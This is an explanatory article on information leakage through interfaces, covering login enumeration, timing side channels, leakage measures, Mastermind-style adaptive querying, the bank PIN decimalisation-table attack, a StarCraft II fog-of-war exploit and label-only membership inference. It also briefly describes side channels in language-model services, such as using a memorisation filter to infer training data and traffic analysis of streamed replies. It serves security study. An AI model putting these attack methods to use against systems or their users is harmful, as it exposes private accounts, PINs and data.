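# Information leakage through the interfaces of machine-learning services and games

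## Interfaces, secrets and what a user can observe

An interface leaks information when a system's responses let someone work out a fact the operator wants to keep secret. Computer scientists have written about the problem since at least 1973, when it concerned programs on shared computers. Today it also concerns word games that hide a solution, services that sell predictions, and language models whose operators withhold the model's instructions, its reasoning or the model itself. A login page can show how such leakage works.

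Suppose a login page asks for a username and a password. It displays "unknown user" if no account has that username, and "wrong password" if the account exists but the password doesn't match. A stranger who can't log in can still find out whether someone has an account by entering that person's email address with a made-up password. On a clinic's website or a dating site, simply having an account may be sensitive information.

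The flaw is common enough to have its own entry in the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a public catalogue of software and hardware flaws maintained by the American non-profit MITRE. The entry, *CWE-204*, includes a short login program of this kind. An attacker can try usernames until the wrong-password message appears, and then needs only the password. *Security problem*, by d0rkpress, reported the same pair of messages on a real site to the developers of WordPress, the website software, who closed the report as a duplicate.

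The interface is everything through which a user can send input to a system and observe its reaction. In this example, it consists of the two text fields, the button and whatever the system returns. The secret is what the operator means to keep from the user, here the list of registered names. An observable is anything the user can see or measure, including error codes, delays, lengths and counts as well as words on a screen. A response difference is a difference between two reactions of the system that depends on the secret. A page that displays "good morning" before noon and "good evening" after six also reacts in two ways, but this is not a response difference because the greeting does not reveal who has an account.

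MITRE recommends displaying "incorrect username or password" for both failures, but this may not be enough. OWASP's *Authentication Cheat Sheet*, guidance from an open community of web-security practitioners, describes a login program that displays the same message in both cases but still reveals which usernames exist. The program looks up the username first and returns the error at once if the user does not exist. If the user exists, it first computes a hash of the password (a scrambled value that sites store in place of the password itself) and checks it against the stored one. This extra work takes time, so a slower error indicates a real account. The corrected program hashes the password whether or not the user exists. OWASP lists other places where responses can differ even when the wording is the same: the numeric status code sent with the page, the password-reset form, and the sign-up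 form that rejects a name already in use.

The delay in that program is a side channel, an observable that carries information about the secret although nobody designed it as an answer. MITRE classifies both delays and messages under *CWE-203*, "Observable Discrepancy", whose subclasses include CWE-204 for differences in responses and *CWE-208* for differences in timing.

A password check can leak the password through its running time if it compares the typed password with the real one character by character and stops at the first mismatch. Each correct leading character makes the check run slightly longer. There are 26⁸, or about 209 billion, possible passwords of eight lowercase letters. Someone who can time the check precisely needs at most 26 attempts for each position, or 208 in total, plus a few to find the length. Over a real network the delays are noisy, so each attempt needs repeating,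 but the search is still easy compared with trying all 209 billion passwords.

### Intended answers, overinformative answers and side channels

Some response differences are necessary. A login page has to disclose whether a name and a password belong together, or nobody could log in. That disclosure is an intended answer. "Wrong password" is an overinformative answer because it reports the failure but also confirms that the account exists. The delay before the message is a side channel. The remedies differ. An operator can reword an overinformative answer, but has to change how the program runs to close a side channel. An intended answer has to stay, so the operator can only limit who receives it and how often.

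Whether a difference in a system's responses counts as a leak depends on what the operator decided to protect. For example, a forum with a public member list reveals nothing new by displaying "unknown user". MITRE notes that a discrepancy in login messages can be a bug or a deliberate design. OWASP concedes that vague errors confuse legitimate users, some of whom give up, and bases the choice between vague and specific messages on how critical the application is.

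An interface can also reveal more than intended when someone combines many answers that it was designed to give. WhatsApp, the messaging service, has to let users check which phone numbers in their address books belong to registered accounts. Gegenhuber, Frenzel and colleagues (2025), in *Hey there! You are using WhatsApp*, point out that this design inherently allows enumeration, in which a stranger submits numbers in bulk and keeps those that are registered. The University of Vienna reported that the researchers checked more than 100 million numbers an hour and confirmed over 3.5 billion active accounts in 245 countries. Each reply was correct, and the fault was the service's failure to limit how many it gave.

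The distinction between intended and unintended channels goes back to Lampson's *A Note on the Confinement Problem* (1973). Lampson considered the reverse case, in which a customer runs someone else's program on private data and wants to stop it from passing the data to the program's owner. The owner must receive a copy of the bill, so the program can encode data in the amount. Lampson called the bill a legitimate channel and estimated that restricting its form would limit what it can carry to between a few bits and a few tens of bits. The program can also vary its load on the machine, which another program running at the same time can detect as a slowdown. Lampson called this a covert channel, one "not intended for information transfer at all". A covert channel in this sense has a sender who wants to get the data out, whereas a side channel can leak data without anyone intending it, as a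 login page might.

Debenedetti, Severi and colleagues (2023), in *Privacy Side Channels in Machine Learning Systems*, use "side channel" more broadly, for leaks from any component around a model, including error messages and filters. One example is a filter that blocks a language model from repeating its training text word for word. The filter is meant to protect privacy, but a blocked output is evidence that the text was in the training data. They used such a filter to find out where the training data of GitHub Copilot, a programming assistant, ended. Under the narrower definition, a visible refusal is an overinformative answer, but the mechanism is the same.

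The distinction is harder to draw in a guessing game, because the player is supposed to extract the secret. Suppose a program picks a whole number from 1 to 100. The player guesses 50 and the program displays "higher". The candidate set, which contains the secrets still consistent with every response so far, shrinks from 100 numbers to 50. The response "higher" is an intended answer, and the game would be unplayable without it.

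The designer might also have the game say "so close!" whenever a guess is within three of the number. After a guess of 50, "Higher, so close!" leaves only 51, 52 and 53. This is still play if the designer meant it as a hint, but it is an overinformative answer if the designer added the phrase as decoration without working out how much it reveals. If the program checks each guess by counting up from 1 to the hidden number, larger numbers produce longer pauses, and a player with an accurate enough clock can infer the number from the pause instead of narrowing it down by guessing.

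If a response leaves three possible values for a secret, it leaves three whether or not the designer intended that. How much a response reveals, which can be expressed in bits, is therefore a separate question from whether it should have revealed it.

### Who is observing

The observer so far has been the user. *From Models to Services* (Zhou, Luo and colleagues, 2026), which sorts 120 studies on the security of language-model services, calls this observer the query-only user, meaning someone who sends requests and reads the responses but has no access to the system's internals. Such a user mostly seeks the operator's own secrets, such as the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training), its identity or its instructions. This user's main advantage is adaptive querying, which means choosing each query based on earlier responses.

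Another customer of the same service can also be an observer. Providers run many customers' requests on shared hardware, so one customer's request can change how long another's takes. The secret at risk is what the other customer typed, which the observer cannot read directly but may be able to infer by measuring these delays.

Anyone positioned along the network, such as whoever runs a café's wireless connection, can also observe the traffic. *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks* (2026) explains that encryption hides the words from this observer but leaves the sizes, directions and timing of the data packets visible. To guard against this, OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, by default adds random characters to the messages it streams to customers' programs to even out their size.

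A defence against one observer can be useless against another. For example, a cap on queries per account slows a user who is probing the service but doesn't affect someone who only watches the network traffic.

### What machine-learning services return

A classifier is a model that sorts an input into one of a fixed set of classes. A typical service takes a photograph and returns a label, such as "cat", and a confidence between 0 and 1. It may label two photographs "cat" but give one a confidence of 0.93 and the other 0.58. This difference depends on the model's weights, which the operator may want to keep secret while selling access to the model.

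A language-model API (application programming interface) lets a customer's program send text to a language model and receive text in return. The reply often contains other information too. According to OpenAI's API reference page, *Create a model response*, the output can be text or a refusal, and the customer can request numbers about each piece of the text.

A language model reads and writes text in pieces called tokens, which are often parts of words. *Tokens*, a lesson from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, divides "The tokenizer rocks." into five tokens: "The", " token", "izer", " rocks" and the full stop. For Claude, a token averages about 3.5 English characters, according to Anthropic's *Glossary*.

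To produce the next token, the model computes a raw score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. It converts the logits into probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the sum of them all. For example, if the vocabulary had only three tokens, with logits 2, 1 and 0, their probabilities would be about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The natural logarithms of these probabilities, called log-probabilities, would be about −0.41, −1.41 and −2.41, which have the same spacing as the logits. Anyone who sees all the log-probabilities therefore knows the logits except for one constant added to every score, so the log-probabilities reveal far more than the text alone. Services that return them usually give only the top few. Open Responses' *Reference Endpoints* (2026), part of a shared specification for such APIs, has a field for how many of the most likely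 tokens the service returned at each position.

The model normally picks the next token at random according to these probabilities, so the same request can produce different text. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is, but Anthropic warns that identical inputs may give different outputs even at temperature zero. An observer who sees two different replies therefore has to repeat the requests to tell a response difference, which depends on the secret, from chance variation.

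Many applications put a system prompt, a block of instructions from the developer, ahead of whatever the user types. According to OpenAI's reference page, system and developer instructions take precedence over the user's, but Zhou and colleagues stress that nothing in current models enforces a boundary between the developer's instructions and the user's text, since both are tokens in one sequence. A login program can keep its password table away from the code that prints error messages, whereas a language model computes each reply from the system prompt and the question together, so any reply may depend on a secret in the system prompt.

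Some models also write out long reasoning before the reply. The part that the provider withholds is called hidden reasoning. Anthropic's documentation for the Claude 4 models described returning a summary while charging for the full reasoning, so the number of tokens billed does not match the number shown. OpenAI's usage record lists reasoning tokens separately. As in Lampson's example, the bill can leak information, but here it gives the customer clues about the provider.

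An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a word or a text, chosen so that similar meanings have similar numbers. Real embeddings have hundreds or thousands of numbers, most of which don't correspond to anything a person could name. Anthropic's lesson starts with two numbers that people can name, cuteness and size, and places "cat" at (8, 3.5). On the same scales, "kitten" could be at (9, 1) and "tiger" at (3, 9), which are values made up for this example.

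Cosine similarity scores the likeness of two embeddings by the cosine of the angle between them. Multiply the lists entry by entry, add up the products, and divide by the product of the two lengths:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

For "cat" and "kitten" the top line is 8 × 9 + 3.5 × 1 = 75.5. The lengths are √(8² + 3.5²) ≈ 8.73 and √(9² + 1²) ≈ 9.06, so the similarity is about 0.95. For "cat" and "tiger" the same steps give 0.67. The score depends only on direction, so doubling both numbers for "cat" would change neither result.

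## Measuring how much a response gives away

The strictest standard for an interface is noninterference, which means that its responses reveal nothing about the secret because changing the secret never changes what the user observes. Goguen and Meseguer (1982) introduced the idea in *Security Policies and Security Models* for computers that several people share. One group of users does not interfere with another if nothing the first group does affects what the second group can see.

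Their formal test compares two runs of the system. The first run executes a sequence of commands from all the users, and the second executes the same sequence without the first group's commands. Each member of the second group must see the same final output in both runs, whatever the sequence. For example, suppose one user must learn nothing about a file that others can create, edit or delete. If the file did not exist at the start, the system must keep reporting to this user that it doesn't exist, whatever the others have done since. This strictness suits a machine that holds both classified and unclassified documents, and SRI, the research institute where Goguen and Meseguer worked, credits the theory with giving military security policies a formal basis.

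A guessing game can't meet this standard, because its replies have to depend on what is hidden. In Mastermind, one player hides a row of coloured pegs and the other tries to guess it. Each guess earns a black hit for every peg of the right colour in the right place, and a white hit for every right colour in the wrong place. If a guess got the same reply whatever the hidden code was, the guesser could never be told they had won, since a guess wins under one code and loses under all the others.

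Even a login page with no side channels violates noninterference, as Bultan notes in *Quantitative Information Flow and Side Channels* (2021), because its intended answer depends on the password. Noninterference therefore can't distinguish a careful login page from a careless one. Goguen and Meseguer also set aside the case in which someone infers forbidden information from permitted answers, and a guessing game consists entirely of such inference. Comparing these systems requires measuring how much each response reveals.

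### Shannon leakage

A small version of Mastermind, with two pegs and three colours (A, B and C), has nine possible codes, from AA to CC. Suppose all nine are equally likely and the player guesses AB.

| Reply | Codes still possible | Chance of this reply |
|---|---|---|
| Two black hits | AB | 1/9 |
| One black hit | AA, AC, BB, CB | 4/9 |
| Two white hits | BA | 1/9 |
| One white hit | BC, CA | 2/9 |
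| No hits | CC | 1/9 |

The usual measure of uncertainty is Shannon entropy. For a secret S that takes the value s with probability p(s), it is

H(S) = −Σ p(s) log₂ p(s)

If N values are equally likely, this comes to log₂ N, so the player starts with log₂ 9 ≈ 3.17 bits of uncertainty. In *An axiomatization of information flow measures*, Alvim, Chatzikokolakis and colleagues (2019) explain this figure as the average number of yes-or-no questions needed to find the secret, if each question splits the remaining possibilities as evenly as it can. The figure equals that average only when every split can be exactly even.

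Shannon leakage is the average fall in this uncertainty. With R for the response, the formula is

Shannon leakage = H(S) − H(S|R), where H(S|R) = Σ p(r) H(S|R = r)

One black hit leaves four codes, or 2 bits of uncertainty, and one white hit leaves two codes, or 1 bit. Each of the other replies leaves only one code, so no uncertainty remains. The average remaining uncertainty is 4/9 × 2 + 2/9 × 1 ≈ 1.11 bits, so the reply to AB leaks about 3.17 − 1.11 = 2.06 bits.

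If the game displays only "right" or "wrong", the player sees "wrong" eight times in nine and still has eight codes to choose from, which is 3 bits of uncertainty. The average uncertainty left is 2.67 bits, and the leakage is only about 0.50 bits. The hits and misses of ordinary Mastermind leak roughly four times as much.

These figures are averages over all the replies the player might have received. In an actual game, "no hits" reveals all 3.17 bits, and "one black hit" reveals 1.17. Soares, Alvim and Fernandes (2025), in *A new measure for dynamic leakage based on quantitative information flow*, call these the static and dynamic perspectives, and consider the theory of the dynamic one less mature. The average helps an operator decide whether to run a system, and the figure for a single run helps a monitor decide whether to stop that run early. A simple case shows one difficulty with measuring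 a single run. Suppose the player knows that the codemaker picks AB half the time and each of the other eight codes one time in sixteen. The starting uncertainty is 2.5 bits. If the player guesses AB and the game displays "wrong", eight equally likely codes remain, and the uncertainty rises to 3 bits. Subtracting the final uncertainty from the starting uncertainty gives a leakage of minus half a bit, even though the player has learned that the code is not AB.

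### The chance of guessing correctly

Geoffrey Smith, a computer scientist at Florida International University, argued in 2009 that Shannon entropy can be high while the secret is easy to guess. Aarhus University's *Quantitative security* (2025), a set of lecture slides, reproduces the argument, which rests on two short programs. Each holds a secret number of 32 binary digits, with all values equally likely. (Smith's version covers longer numbers as well.)

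One program prints a random 32-bit secret in full if it is divisible by eight, and otherwise prints 1. A second program always prints the secret's last five binary digits. The first reveals the entire secret one time in eight. The second leaves 27 digits unknown, so a single guess has about a 1 in 134 million chance of being right. Yet by Shannon's measure the first leaks about 4.17 bits and the second leaks 5, so an operator who relied on that measure would wrongly choose the first program.

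Smith proposed measuring the chance of success directly. The vulnerability of a secret, V(S), is the probability of its likeliest value, which is also the best chance anyone has of guessing it in one try. After a response, the chance is an average over the possible responses:

V(S|R) = Σ p(r) × (probability of the likeliest secret given r)

Min-entropy leakage is the logarithm of the factor by which this chance grows:

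min-entropy leakage = log₂ ( V(S|R) / V(S) )

In the small Mastermind game, the player starts with a 1/9 chance of guessing the code. The reply to AB divides the nine codes into five groups, and the player names one code from the group the reply indicates. This guess is right for one code in each group, so the chance rises to 5/9 and the leakage is log₂ 5 ≈ 2.32 bits. The bare verdict gives only two groups, so the chance rises to 2/9 and the leakage is 1 bit. Smith proved in general that if all secrets are equally likely and the response contains no randomness, the chance grows by a factor equal to the number of distinct responses, whatever the sizes of the groups.

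By this measure, Smith's first program leaks about 29 bits and the second leaks 5, which ranks them correctly. But min-entropy leakage can also miss differences between programs, as Smith pointed out. A third program, which prints everything except the last three binary digits, also leaks 29 bits, but it always narrows the secret to eight values. An attacker with eight guesses is certain to find the secret from the third program, but has only about a one-in-eight chance with the first.

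The right measure therefore depends on what the observer is trying to do. Alvim and colleagues describe a more general measure, g-vulnerability, in which the analyst specifies how much the observer gains from each action under each secret and then computes the best expected gain. The gain can reflect several tries, partial knowledge or a penalty for wrong guesses. If the Mastermind player may name two codes after the reply to AB, the chance that one of them is right is 7/9, up from 2/9 without the reply. For a bank that locks an account after three wrong passwords, the analyst would allow three guesses.

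### How many replies a secret can withstand

Most observers can ask more than once. Suppose that each reply has k possible values and contains no randomness. A series of n replies can then take at most kⁿ different forms, and the entropy of anything with kⁿ forms is at most n log₂ k bits. The replies can't leak more than that, by either measure. To be certain of a secret among N possibilities, the observer needs each of them to produce a different series, so kⁿ must be at least N. Taking logarithms gives

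n ≥ log N / log k

This limit also applies when a player chooses queries adaptively. Under a fixed plan, the replies so far determine the next guess, so two codes that produce the same replies lead to the same guesses and remain indistinguishable.

In the small game, N is 9 and k is 5, so one reply can't be enough, but two always are. After "one black hit", for instance, the player can guess AC, which gets a different reply for each of the four remaining codes. The full game has four pegs and six colours, which makes 1,296 codes and 14 possible replies. Two replies can distinguish at most 14² = 196 codes and three at most 14³ = 2,744, so at least three are necessary. A word game such as Semantle, which returns a numerical score, has far more possible replies, so the bound allows a quicker win.

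The bound is a minimum, and many systems are far safer than it implies. If the only replies are "right" and "wrong", the formula gives a minimum of four replies for nine codes, but an unlucky player needs eight because each "wrong" eliminates only one code. This is why a password can survive a login page that answers every guess truthfully. *Optimal schemes for combinatorial query problems with integer feedback* (2022) contains a similar result for a version of Mastermind that reports black hits only. With n positions and k colours, the number of guesses needed grows in proportion to n log k / log n + k. The first term matches the bound from counting replies. The second dominates when there are many colours, since a guess with no hits rules out just one colour in each position.

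An observer may also settle for being probably right, and the replies may be noisy. Kaneko and Baldwin (2025), in *Bits Leaked per Query*, derive a bound for this case. If the secret has K equally likely values, each reply leaks I bits by Shannon's measure, and the observer accepts a probability ε of being wrong, then the number of replies is at least

((1 − ε) log₂ K − 1) / I

For a million values, a 10% chance of error and a tenth of a bit per reply, the formula gives 170 replies. It relies on Fano's inequality, a standard result that links remaining uncertainty to the chance of error. The inequality can be loose, as in Smith's example of the five printed digits, where it implies only that a single guess fails at least 81% of the time, when in fact the guess almost always fails.

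Kaneko and Baldwin extend the bound to adaptive observers by setting *I* to the leakage of the most revealing single query. This works only if *I* also covers queries made after the observer has learned something. Suppose a 16-bit number lies in one of four drawers, and the secret is both the drawer and the number. Opening a drawer at random reveals about 4.8 bits on average, because the drawer is empty three times out of four. Asking which drawer holds the number reveals 2 bits. But an observer who asks first and then opens that drawer learns all 18 bits in two queries, well above the 9.6 bits the bound would allow. The simpler limit of n log₂ k still holds, because the number of possible replies does not depend on what the observer already knows.

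### Adaptive querying as repeated splitting

Köpf and Basin's *An information-theoretic model for adaptive side-channel attacks* (2007) describes this kind of questioning as repeated splitting of the candidate set. The paper assumes that the observer knows exactly how the system works and has unlimited computing power. Each query groups the possible secrets by the response they would produce, and the actual response identifies the group that contains the secret. The observer then chooses another query to split that group further. A complete strategy is a tree, with the full candidate set at the root and a branch for every response.

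Their small example has four keys, numbered 1 to 4, and three available queries. One query separates key 1 from the rest, another separates 1 and 2 from 3 and 4, and the last separates key 4 from the rest. An adaptive observer can always identify the key with two queries, starting with the even split. If the answer is "1 or 2", the observer next uses the query that isolates key 1, and otherwise the one that isolates key 4. Someone who had to fix the queries in advance would need all three, since any two leave one pair of keys unseparated.

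From such trees, Köpf and Basin compute the uncertainty that remains after n queries by the best possible strategy. This curve, which can only fall or stay level as n increases, shows an operator how much secrecy is left. Finding the best strategy by exhaustive search is feasible only for tiny systems, because the number of trees grows too fast. They therefore also use a greedy method, which picks whichever query leaves the least uncertainty after the next response. They tried it on simulated circuits for arithmetic used in encryption, with running time as the observable. For exponentiation with keys of up to eight bits, one timing measurement left some uncertainty about the key, and a second could remove the rest. The method has to list every possible key, so it doesn't scale to keys of realistic length.

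Decades earlier, *The Computer as Master Mind* (Knuth, 1976) presented a greedy strategy for Mastermind. Each guess makes the largest group of codes that could remain as small as possible, and Knuth proved that this always wins the full game within five guesses. In one game that he describes, the first three replies reduce the 1,296 possible codes to 256, then 44, then 7, and the fourth identifies the code. Counting gives a minimum of three replies, but three can't always be enough, because every first guess can leave at least 256 codes and two more replies distinguish at most 196.

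Earlier replies had already ruled out the fourth guess in that game as the answer. Knuth called it "a brilliant stroke" because it distinguished all seven remaining codes from one another, which none of the seven could have done. A player who wanted the best chance of winning on that turn would have guessed one of the seven instead.

An observer can need fewer queries when each one can depend on earlier answers. For Mastermind with n positions and n colours, *Playing Mastermind with Many Colors* (2012) proves that the number of guesses must grow at least in proportion to n log n if they are all fixed in advance. *Mastermind with a Linear Number of Queries* (Martinsson, 2020) gives an adaptive method that, with high probability, needs only a number proportional to n. This matches the counting bound up to a constant factor and settled a question that had been open for almost 40 years.

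In *Quantitative Information Flow under Generic Leakage Functions and Adaptive Adversaries*, Boreale and Pampaloni prove that an observer who follows a fixed list of queries can extract as much in total as one who chooses each query based on earlier answers. If there are *N* available queries, the fixed list needs to be at most *N* times as long as the adaptive strategy. Testing fixed lists may therefore be enough for a small database that permits only a few different queries. The bound is of little use for an interface that accepts any text, because the number of available queries is enormous.

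### Noisy responses

So far, each response has either ruled out a secret or left it possible. Timing measurements over a network are rarely that conclusive. *Online Synthesis of Adaptive Side-Channel Attacks Based On Noisy Observations* (Bang, Rosner and Bultan, 2018) considers a program that compares a secret number with the user's input and takes one second if the secret is no larger than the input, or two seconds if it is larger. An observer who can measure these times exactly can halve the set of possible secrets with each input. Network delays add to the times, so a reading of 2.3 seconds makes one case more likely than the other but excludes neither.

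The observer then has to keep a probability for every possible secret and update it by Bayes' rule. This means multiplying each secret's old probability by the chance that the secret would produce the observed response, then rescaling the results so that they add up to 1. Suppose the secret is equally likely to be any number from 1 to 8, the observer tests whether it is at most 4, and the reading is correct 80% of the time. After one reading of "at most 4", each number from 1 to 4 has a probability of 0.2, and each from 5 to 8 has 0.05. A second reading of "at most 4" raises the probability that the secret is in the lower half from 80% to 94%. If the second reading is "above 4" instead, all eight numbers return to 1/8. A perfect reading would leak 1 bit, while the first noisy reading leaks about 0.28 bits.

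Some noisy responses still eliminate candidates. In an example from Alvim and colleagues with three equally likely secrets, one response rules out the second secret and changes the probabilities of the first and third to 2/3 and 1/3. Boreale and Pampaloni account for both effects by labelling each point of the strategy tree with a probability distribution instead of a set of candidates.

Bang and colleagues built a tool that works this way. It first measures how long each type of program behaviour takes over a thousand runs. It then repeatedly picks the input with the highest expected information gain and updates its probabilities. They tested it on an employee database written for a US defence research programme, in which a search takes a different amount of time if its range includes a restricted employee number. With ten employees and numbers up to 10,000, the tool needed 77 queries and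 about four and a half minutes. Picking out one number in 10,000 from noise-free yes-or-no replies would have taken at least 14 queries, so noise and imperfect splits made the search longer but not impractical.

Repeating a query helps an observer only if the noise is fresh each time, because a system that always makes the same error reveals nothing new when asked again. Fresh noise mostly delays the leak, which is why differential privacy, a method of adding calibrated noise to answers, has to account for repeated queries. Backes and Köpf (2008), in *Formally Bounding the Side-Channel Leakage in Unknown-Message Attacks*, reached a similar result for message blinding, a common countermeasure against timing attacks that randomises the data a device works on. Blinding slows the leak, but an observer who takes enough measurements still recovers all of the secret information.

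## What an unchanged result reveals

A user can learn about a secret from an action that seems to do nothing. If some secrets would have made the output change, an output that stays the same is evidence against those secrets. If every possible secret would have left the output alone, its staying the same is worthless as evidence. Bayes' rule covers both cases in one line. For a secret s,

P(s | no change) = P(s) × P(no change | s) / P(no change)

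Suppose a guard in a computer game hides in one of ten rooms, all equally likely. The player can ring a bell that brings the guard out of rooms 1 to 4 but is inaudible in the other six. If nobody appears, the probability for each of the first four rooms drops to zero, and the probability for each of the others rises from 1/10 to 1/6. If the guard instead ignores a quarter of the bells he hears, he stays put 70% of the time. When he doesn't appear, the first four rooms then have a combined probability of 0.4 × 0.25 / 0.7, or about 14%, down from 40%. If the guard is deaf, he is certain to stay put whichever room he is in, so the probabilities don't change.

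The player has to know how far the bell carries. Someone who wrongly believes that the guard can hear it in rooms 1 to 4 will cross off four rooms for no reason. Silence also rules out more rooms when the bell reaches more of them. If it carried to nine of the ten, silence from an obedient guard would show that he is in the tenth.

### The bank's PIN check

*Decimalisation table attacks for PIN cracking* (Bond and Zieliński, 2003) applied this reasoning to cash machines. The attacker is a dishonest bank programmer who can send requests to the bank's hardware security module but can't see inside it. The module is a tamper-resistant computer that holds the secret keys, checks PINs and returns only "correct" or "wrong". A four-digit PIN has 10,000 possible values, so the designers expected an attacker to need about 5,000 guesses on average, but Bond and Zieliński needed only about 15.

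The weakness was in how the module worked out the right PIN. Using a method from IBM's early cash machines, it encrypts the account number with a secret key and keeps the first four digits of the result. These digits are hexadecimal (0 to 9 and A to F), but a keypad has no letters, so a conversion table called the decimalisation table turns each one into an ordinary digit. The usual table leaves 0 to 9 unchanged and turns A to F into 0 to 5. If the customer has chosen a different PIN, the module also adds a stored number called the offset, digit by digit and without carrying.

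The key never left the module, but many modules accepted the table as part of each request, because their designers didn't consider it sensitive. The programmer could therefore alter the table and see whether the verdict changed.

*Guessing Bank PINs by Winning a Mastermind Game* (Focardi and Luccio, 2011) gives an example in which the converted digits are 1265 and the offset is 4732, which makes the PIN 5997. The check starts from the customer's correct PIN, still encrypted, so the result with the genuine table is "correct". The attacker then alters the table to turn every 0 into a 1. The converted digits contain no 0, so they stay 1265 and the result is still "correct". This unchanged result rules out every PIN whose converted digits include a 0. If the table turns every 1 into a 2 instead, the digits become 2265 and the result changes to "wrong", so the converted digits must include a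 1. The attacker can locate it by lowering one digit of the offset at a time until the two alterations cancel and the result returns to "correct".

An ordinary wrong guess eliminates one PIN in 10,000. If all PINs are equally likely, a guess leaks about 0.0015 bits on average. Bond and Zieliński's adaptive version leaks far more per query by testing several digits at once. In their sample run, the first query uses a table that turns 0 and 6 into 1 and everything else into 0, with a trial PIN of 0000. The reply is "correct", so the PIN contains neither a 0 nor a 6, and only 8⁴ = 4,096 candidates are left. On average that query leaks about 0.98 bits, close to the 1-bit maximum for a reply with two values. Twelve more queries identify the PIN as 3491. The PIN check gave the same two replies as a login page, but the attacker controlled the table and could choose how each reply would divide the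 candidates.

Bond and Zieliński ran the adaptive method on all 10,000 PINs and found that it needed 15 guesses on average and 24 at worst. A simpler scheme, which tests the ten digits in turn and then tries the possible arrangements, needed about 24 on average and 46 at worst. They also extracted PINs from a real IBM module. They estimated that, at the speed of a typical module, a programmer could obtain about 7,000 PINs in a half-hour lunch break, compared with 24 PINs by trying them one at a time.

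Focardi and Luccio defined an extended version of Mastermind and proved that cracking a PIN is a special case of it. In the extended game, the guesser may put a set of colours in each position and scores a black hit if the set contains the hidden colour. Ordinary Mastermind is the special case in which every set has one member. In the PIN attack, the colours are the ten digits, and each query corresponds to a guess whose sets contain the digits for which the changes to the table and the offset cancel out. The module returns "correct" when all four positions score black hits and "wrong" otherwise. The attacker therefore gets less detailed replies than a Mastermind player but can ask broader questions. In one of their published strategies, for example, a single query tests whether all four digits are among 7, 8 and 9.

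Using a version of Knuth's greedy strategy, Focardi and Luccio reduced the average to 14.47 calls for four-digit PINs and 19.3 for five-digit ones. The improvement is larger than it looks next to Bond and Zieliński's 15, because that figure assumes an attacker who can submit chosen trial PINs. Focardi and Luccio's attacker has only the customer's encrypted PIN, and in that case Bond and Zieliński needed 16.5 calls and later work needed 16.145. Little further improvement is possible for four-digit PINs, since Focardi and Luccio also proved that no strategy can average fewer than 13.362 calls.

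If a bank uses the standard table, the module should simply refuse any other. For banks with their own tables, Bond and Zieliński recommended cryptographic protection, so that the module accepts only authorised ones. They warned that a check for obviously degenerate tables would miss small alterations to a genuine one. A lockout that counts wrong guesses also misses some queries, because a result that stays "correct" doesn't add to the count. In the long run, Bond and Zieliński preferred to abandon the tables and store randomly generated PINs in an encrypted database. Replacing modules across the world's bank networks is expensive, so Focardi and Luccio, with other colleagues, had also proposed a cheaper integrity check. By their account, it makes the attacks 50,000 times slower but doesn't prevent them.

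### A worker's path in StarCraft II

An unchanged verdict from the PIN check has only one explanation, but an unchanged result in StarCraft II, Blizzard's 2010 strategy game, could have several. Players send workers to mine minerals, which pay for an army, and a "fog of war" hides whatever a player's own units and buildings can't see. Finding the opponent's base early is a large advantage and normally requires sending a scout.

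An undated Dot Esports report described a way to detect an opponent's hidden workers. A player can set a rally point, the place where newly built workers go automatically. If the rally point is a mineral patch where another worker is already mining, the game redirects the path to the nearest free patch, which spares players from directing each new worker by hand. But the game applied the same rule to patches under the fog and took the opponent's hidden workers into account. A player could set the rally point on a distant patch and watch the path. If it shifted to a neighbouring patch, an enemy was mining the first one. The trick used only the game's ordinary controls, unlike a map hack, which is software that exposes the hidden map.

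An unchanged path was harder to interpret. The opponent may have had no base there, or may have had one but not sent a worker to that particular patch. Every patch in the base could also have had a worker already, so the path stayed the same because no patch was free.

How much an unchanged path reveals therefore depends on the stage of the match. Suppose, with invented probabilities, that the opponent is equally likely to have started in any of three places, and the player tests one patch in the first. Early on, the opponent has too few workers to fill a base. If an opponent there would have a 90% chance of mining the patch, an unchanged path cuts the chance that the base is there from 33% to about 5%. Later, a base there might have an 80% chance of being full, and the path would certainly shift if it were not. An unchanged path then cuts the chance only to 29%. If a base there would certainly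 be full, the chance stays at 33%.

Testing more patches in the same place makes only one of these explanations less likely, that the player happened to pick a free patch in an occupied base. An empty base and a full one both leave every path unchanged. Dot Esports suggested that players could also use the exploit to check whether an opponent had pulled workers away from mining to join an attack. An unchanged path could mislead them, because the path stays the same both when all the workers have left and when they occupy every patch.

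The report probably dates from before November 2015, because it mentions "10 pools", an early attack from a ten-worker opening. Matches have begun with twelve workers since the expansion Legacy of the Void came out in 2015, according to Twogpedia's *StarCraft 2 Patch 5.0.16 Overhauls Economy on PTR*. Dot Esports thought the flaw had likely existed since the game's launch. Nobody had yet found a specific case of its use in a professional match.

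It is unclear whether Blizzard fixed the bug. Its community manager promised more information "soon", but the published patch notes for the most likely period don't list a fix. Neither Blizzard's *StarCraft II 2.0.11 Patch Notes* nor its *StarCraft II Patch 2.1 Notes* include one, although the latter list fixes for other bugs that revealed a ship's position to the enemy. The StarCraft Wiki reproduces notes from January 2014 to May 2015, except those for version 2.1.3, and they don't mention rally points. This is fairly weak evidence that the bug remained, because Blizzard could have fixed it without listing the change, or in a version these notes don't cover.

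The game already had a safer rule for direct orders to mine a patch. According to Dot Esports, the exploit didn't work with these orders because the worker chose where to mine only on arrival, when the player could already see the patch.

### Labels that survive a disturbance

The same reasoning can be used for membership inference, which means trying to determine whether a particular record was in a machine-learning model's training data. *Label-Only Membership Inference Attacks* (Choquette-Choo, Tramèr and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the harm with a model trained on cancer patients' data to predict their reaction to a drug. Learning that a person's record was in the training data reveals that the person has cancer, even if the model's predictions do not.

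Earlier attacks relied on confidence scores, because models tend to assign higher confidence to examples they trained on. An operator could respond by returning only the label. Choquette-Choo and colleagues showed that an attacker can still recover much the same information by altering the input and checking whether the label changes.

The idea is easiest to see in logistic regression, a simple model that separates two classes with a flat boundary. For an input x on the positive side, where h(x) is the model's confidence in that class, w is its list of weights and σ⁻¹(h) = ln(h / (1 − h)),

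distance to the boundary = σ⁻¹(h(x)) / |w|

If |w| is 2, a confidence of 0.88 means the input is at a distance of about 1 from the boundary, and a confidence of 0.98 means it is at about 2. Ranking inputs by distance therefore gives the same order as ranking them by confidence. An attacker who sees only labels can estimate the distance by finding the smallest change to the input that flips the label. The formula isn't exact for deep neural networks, because their boundaries are curved, but Choquette-Choo and colleagues expected the relationship to hold well enough to be useful.

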